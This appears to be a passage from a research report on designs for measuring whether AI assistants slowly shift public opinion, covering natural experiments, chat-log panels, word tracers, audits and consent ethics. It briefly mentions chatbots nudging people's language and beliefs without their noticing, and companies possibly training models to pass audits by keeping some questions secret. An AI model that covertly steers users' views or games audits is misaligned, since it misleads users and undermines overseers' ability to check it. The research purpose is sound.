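*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) extended this work by using the channel's position in the cable lineup, which affects how much people watch but isn't related to the local characteristics that predict voting. Among viewers who watched an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) also extended it, following the channel's influence from 2000 to 2020, and found that it had moved Americans' ideology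 and party identity to the right. This is a precedent for a slanted source changing a population's politics over decades, although viewers could tell which channel they were watching.

AI assistants are harder to study this way because most of them became available everywhere at once. Researchers would need to use smaller differences in access, such as an AI search feature that reaches one country before its neighbour, or a phone company that changes its default assistant in some regions. The default is the closest equivalent to a channel's position in a TV lineup, since it affects how much people use an assistant but doesn't depend on their opinions.

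National bans provide sharper breaks in access. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. The ban also led more people to use tools that bypass internet blocks, so living in Italy soon became a poor measure of who had access.

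Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the country's ban on ChatGPT, and Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study how open-source programmers write code, share knowledge and learn skills. These studies concern work rather than public opinion, and the ban lasted only about four weeks, which is too short to detect a slow drift in beliefs.

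An outage of a few hours is brief, but it could show whether people respond by checking sources, asking a colleague or leaving a question unanswered. Model updates last longer, so researchers could survey users of an updated assistant and users of an unchanged one before and after the update. However, an update usually changes the assistant's abilities and tone along with any slant, so it would be hard to tell which change affected users' beliefs.

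### Linking opinions to chat logs

Most surveys ask people how often they use AI, which is a poor measure of exposure. In a follow-up to the trial of AI breaks, people from the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the control group did, a difference of 0.43 SD. Account records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference. The records covered fewer people and only ChatGPT, so the self-reports weren't necessarily wrong, but a study using only the self-reports would have reached a different conclusion from one using only the records.

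Logs can also show changes that people don't report. Akbulut and colleagues found that the amount of personal information people shared grew faster when their assistant remembered earlier conversations than when it didn't. Yet the two groups rated their conversations as equally intimate.

A study of drift could survey a panel every three months and ask its members to donate their chat logs. Researchers would count the answers about traffic charges that each person received, score which way those answers leaned, and check whether the person's opinion later moved in that direction. The repeated surveys would also show whether opinions moved before or after people received the answers. This method can't fully establish that the answers changed anyone's opinion, because someone who is already starting to favor the charge may ask about its benefits. Researchers could also rerun the donated questions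 on other assistants to see what answers each person would have received from them.

People with embarrassing or sensitive conversations may refuse to donate their chat logs, and logs often contain details about friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part. In the AI-break study, about three-quarters of those who answered the follow-up shared usage data, but this included only times and message counts, and fewer would probably share the full text. Software on the participant's device could reduce the privacy risk by extracting the answers on chosen topics and deleting the rest.

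### Words and errors as tracers

A tracer is a feature typical of AI output that researchers can follow as it spreads among people. The best-known is the word "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in podcasts. They chose speech because a writer may paste in ChatGPT's words without adopting them. An updated version of the paper covers 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted conversation, up to April 2026.

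The researchers had GPT models edit human-written texts, then scored each word by how much more often it appeared after editing. For each high-scoring word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT doesn't use unusually often but whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with various false, earlier release dates, they found no such rise.

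Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample covering all subjects. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. If people avoid a word once they associate it with AI, its decline doesn't mean AI's other influence has declined.

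Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence people's language without their noticing, though the experiment measured the effect over minutes rather than months.

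The spread of a word like "delve" shows that AI's word choices can reach everyday speech, perhaps including the speech of people who never use AI, but it isn't evidence of changed beliefs. Someone can say "delve" while disagreeing with everything ChatGPT has told them, because using the word doesn't commit them to any claim about the world. Opinions may also spread differently from words, because people have little reason to resist a synonym but may have arguments, experience and friends to support their view of, for example, a traffic charge.

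Chatbot errors are especially useful for tracing beliefs back to AI. In the study of conspiracy theories about Charlie Kirk's assassination, Costello and colleagues found 34 conversations in which the chatbot wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data predated the event. Researchers could collect errors that several assistants make but that rarely appear in older text, then ask about them in surveys. If more and more people gave the same wrong answer, AI would be a likely source. A company may correct an error at any time, but if the date of the correction is known, researchers could measure how long the false belief lasts afterward.

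Researchers could also randomise a harmless tracer, such as a choice of wording. An assistant could call the traffic charge an "entry fee" in some workplaces and a "road charge" in others, after researchers had checked that neither name affects support for it. If people who had never used the assistant began to use the term assigned to their workplace, this would directly measure how far the wording had spread beyond the assistant's users.

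### Repeated audits

In a repeated audit, researchers put the same questions to the same assistants every week or month and score the answers. The daily tests of 12 models during the 2024 US election campaign are the largest example in this report. An audit needs several wordings of each question and several answers to each wording, because answers vary by chance. It should also test the assistants' summaries and edits, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's stated opinions only weakly predict the slant in its edits. Keeping some questions secret would stop companies from training their models to pass.

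Audits measure how slanted an assistant's answers are, but not how those answers affect what people believe. An assistant might give very slanted answers on a subject nobody asks about. Another might become less slanted while its audience triples, so people receive more slanted answers in total. Audits also can't show whether users believed what they read. They are still a cheap way to find out which beliefs to track, which way to expect them to shift, and when a model changed.

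### Measuring truth-seeking

A study that measured only opinions could miss a change in how people find out what is true. Measuring several outcomes would capture more of that change.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Questions with documented answers, including some that assistants often get wrong | People looking up answers during the survey |
| Calibration | Confidence compared with the share of answers that are right | Too few questions per person |
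| Spread of opinion | The SD of answers, and the correlation between people's errors | AI-written responses |
| Source-checking | How often people open the sources when some summaries misstate them | People checking more because researchers are watching |
| Willingness to say "I don't know" | Questions that nobody could answer, such as one about an invented law | People guessing to please the researcher |
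| Speed of correction | Days until half of those who gave an outdated figure give the revised one | Differences in how widely the press reports each revision |

Calibration means that people's confidence matches how often they are right. The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together. It is the squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a resident is 90% sure of two statements about traffic:

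- The first is true, so the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- The second is false, so the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A resident who is always 90% sure but right only 70% of the time also averages 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), because overconfidence cancels the benefit of being right more often than chance. If they had said 70% each time, they would have averaged 0.21.

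People's accuracy, confidence and willingness to share false claims don't necessarily change together. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a trial in three countries that compared a chatbot and two simpler aids with a control group. Only the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones (by about 0.1 SD), but all three aids made people less willing to share false claims. In India, the chatbot also lowered confidence by 0.14 SD. The researchers suggest that people had become appropriately less certain, but they warn against reading much into one result among many. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before, which a Brier score could help show.

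Researchers should test people both with and without their AI assistants. Someone may be more accurate than before with AI but less accurate without it, and averaging the two results would hide the change.

### One combined programme

Each design is prone to a different error, so a programme that combined them could check one result against another. The sample sizes below are rough estimates, based on the sample-size rule explained earlier and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

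| Part | Size | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit | 1,000 questions, five answers each, on six assistants | Which way answers lean, and when they change |
| One-year trial with two opposite slants | 1,350 people per group | A gap of 0.1 SD between the groups |
| One-month trial without AI | 830 people per group | A shift of 0.1 SD in people who stop |
| Panel with donated logs | 1,000 people | A correlation of 0.09 between slanted answers and change of opinion |
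| Yearly survey of new random samples | 3,000 people, 500 of them in person | A change of about 0.07 SD between two surveys |
| Company group on an older model | 157,000 survey responses per group | A difference of 0.01 SD |

The sample size for the one-year trial assumes that opinions at the start and end correlate at 0.7 and that 60% of people stay to the end. Adding a balanced group, and enough people to detect a 0.05 SD shift from it in either direction, would raise the total from 2,700 to about 16,000. Recruiting that many would take about 25 million emails if people joined at the same rate as in the field experiment. The one-month trial assumes that the correlation is 0.85, that 80% of people finish, and that 81% of those asked to stop using AI do so.

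Only a company could realistically run the last part. If 5% of users answered a survey, each group would need about 3 million people, or 0.3% of the users of a service with a billion users.

The trial, the logs and the survey are more useful together, because researchers can use the first two to predict what the survey will find. Suppose the one-year trial finds that ten slanted answers move opinion by 0.05 SD, and the logs show that the average resident receives four such answers a year. If the effects add up and none of them fades, AI should move average opinion by about 0.02 SD a year. The yearly survey would miss a change that small at first, but could detect the total of about 0.08 SD after four years. If the survey found a shift of 0.12 SD in the first year, most of it would probably have another cause, or have reached people through friends and newspapers, which the logs don't cover.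 Publishing the prediction before the survey would stop researchers from fitting the explanation to the result.

### Access to company data

Outside researchers can run audits and small trials without permission from AI companies, but they can't see when a company changed a system prompt, how many people in a region asked about a referendum, or which users received a new model first. Knowing who received a new model first could be especially valuable. If a company releases the model to a random share of its users, researchers could run an experiment at little extra cost by surveying users with and without it.

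Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for companies' unpublished data. A national regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, then requests the data from the company. The research must help people understand or reduce "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and civic discourse.

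This duty applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI features inside a designated service, such as Google's search summaries or Grok's explanations of posts on X, are the most likely to be covered. A chatbot with its own app is covered only if the Commission has designated it. Companies can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

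The Act provides access to data but doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment, such as keeping some users on an older model. Researchers would still need a voluntary agreement for that, preferably one that lets them publish whatever they find. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that existing EU law may not be enough to deal with AI's influence on collective opinion. They could audit Grok because X had published the chatbot's instructions.

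### Consent and covert trials

Studies of unnoticed influence withhold some information from participants, which may be unfair if they withhold too much. Before people joined their study, Kalla and colleagues told them that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not name the topic. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review, and the team monitored conversations for sensitive or unsafe exchanges.

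The wording of the consent form can also change the result. If a short warning can roughly halve AI's persuasive effect, as Orchinik and Rand found, a detailed consent form might remove much of the influence researchers want to measure. One compromise is for researchers to tell participants that they are withholding some details and will reveal them at the end. They could also randomise participants between two acceptable versions of the form to estimate how much the wording matters.

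Researchers need to tell participants afterwards what happened. Akbulut and colleagues told everyone, including those who dropped out, which group they had been in, and offered to delete their data. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, participants received the correction immediately after the conversation. Over a year of slanted answers, participants might repeat some of them to relatives outside the study, and no correction would reach those relatives.

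A large experiment could also affect an election. If a company gave 10 million voters slanted answers that shifted their votes by one percentage point, about 100,000 votes would move. Researchers can reduce this risk by avoiding subjects on an upcoming ballot and by giving opposite slants to equal numbers of people, so that the effects roughly cancel across the population. They can also vary the direction of the slant by topic, so that nobody receives a year of answers favouring the same party. Replacing a slanted answer with a more balanced one is easier to justify than adding a new slant, and it comes closer to measuring the influence people already experience.
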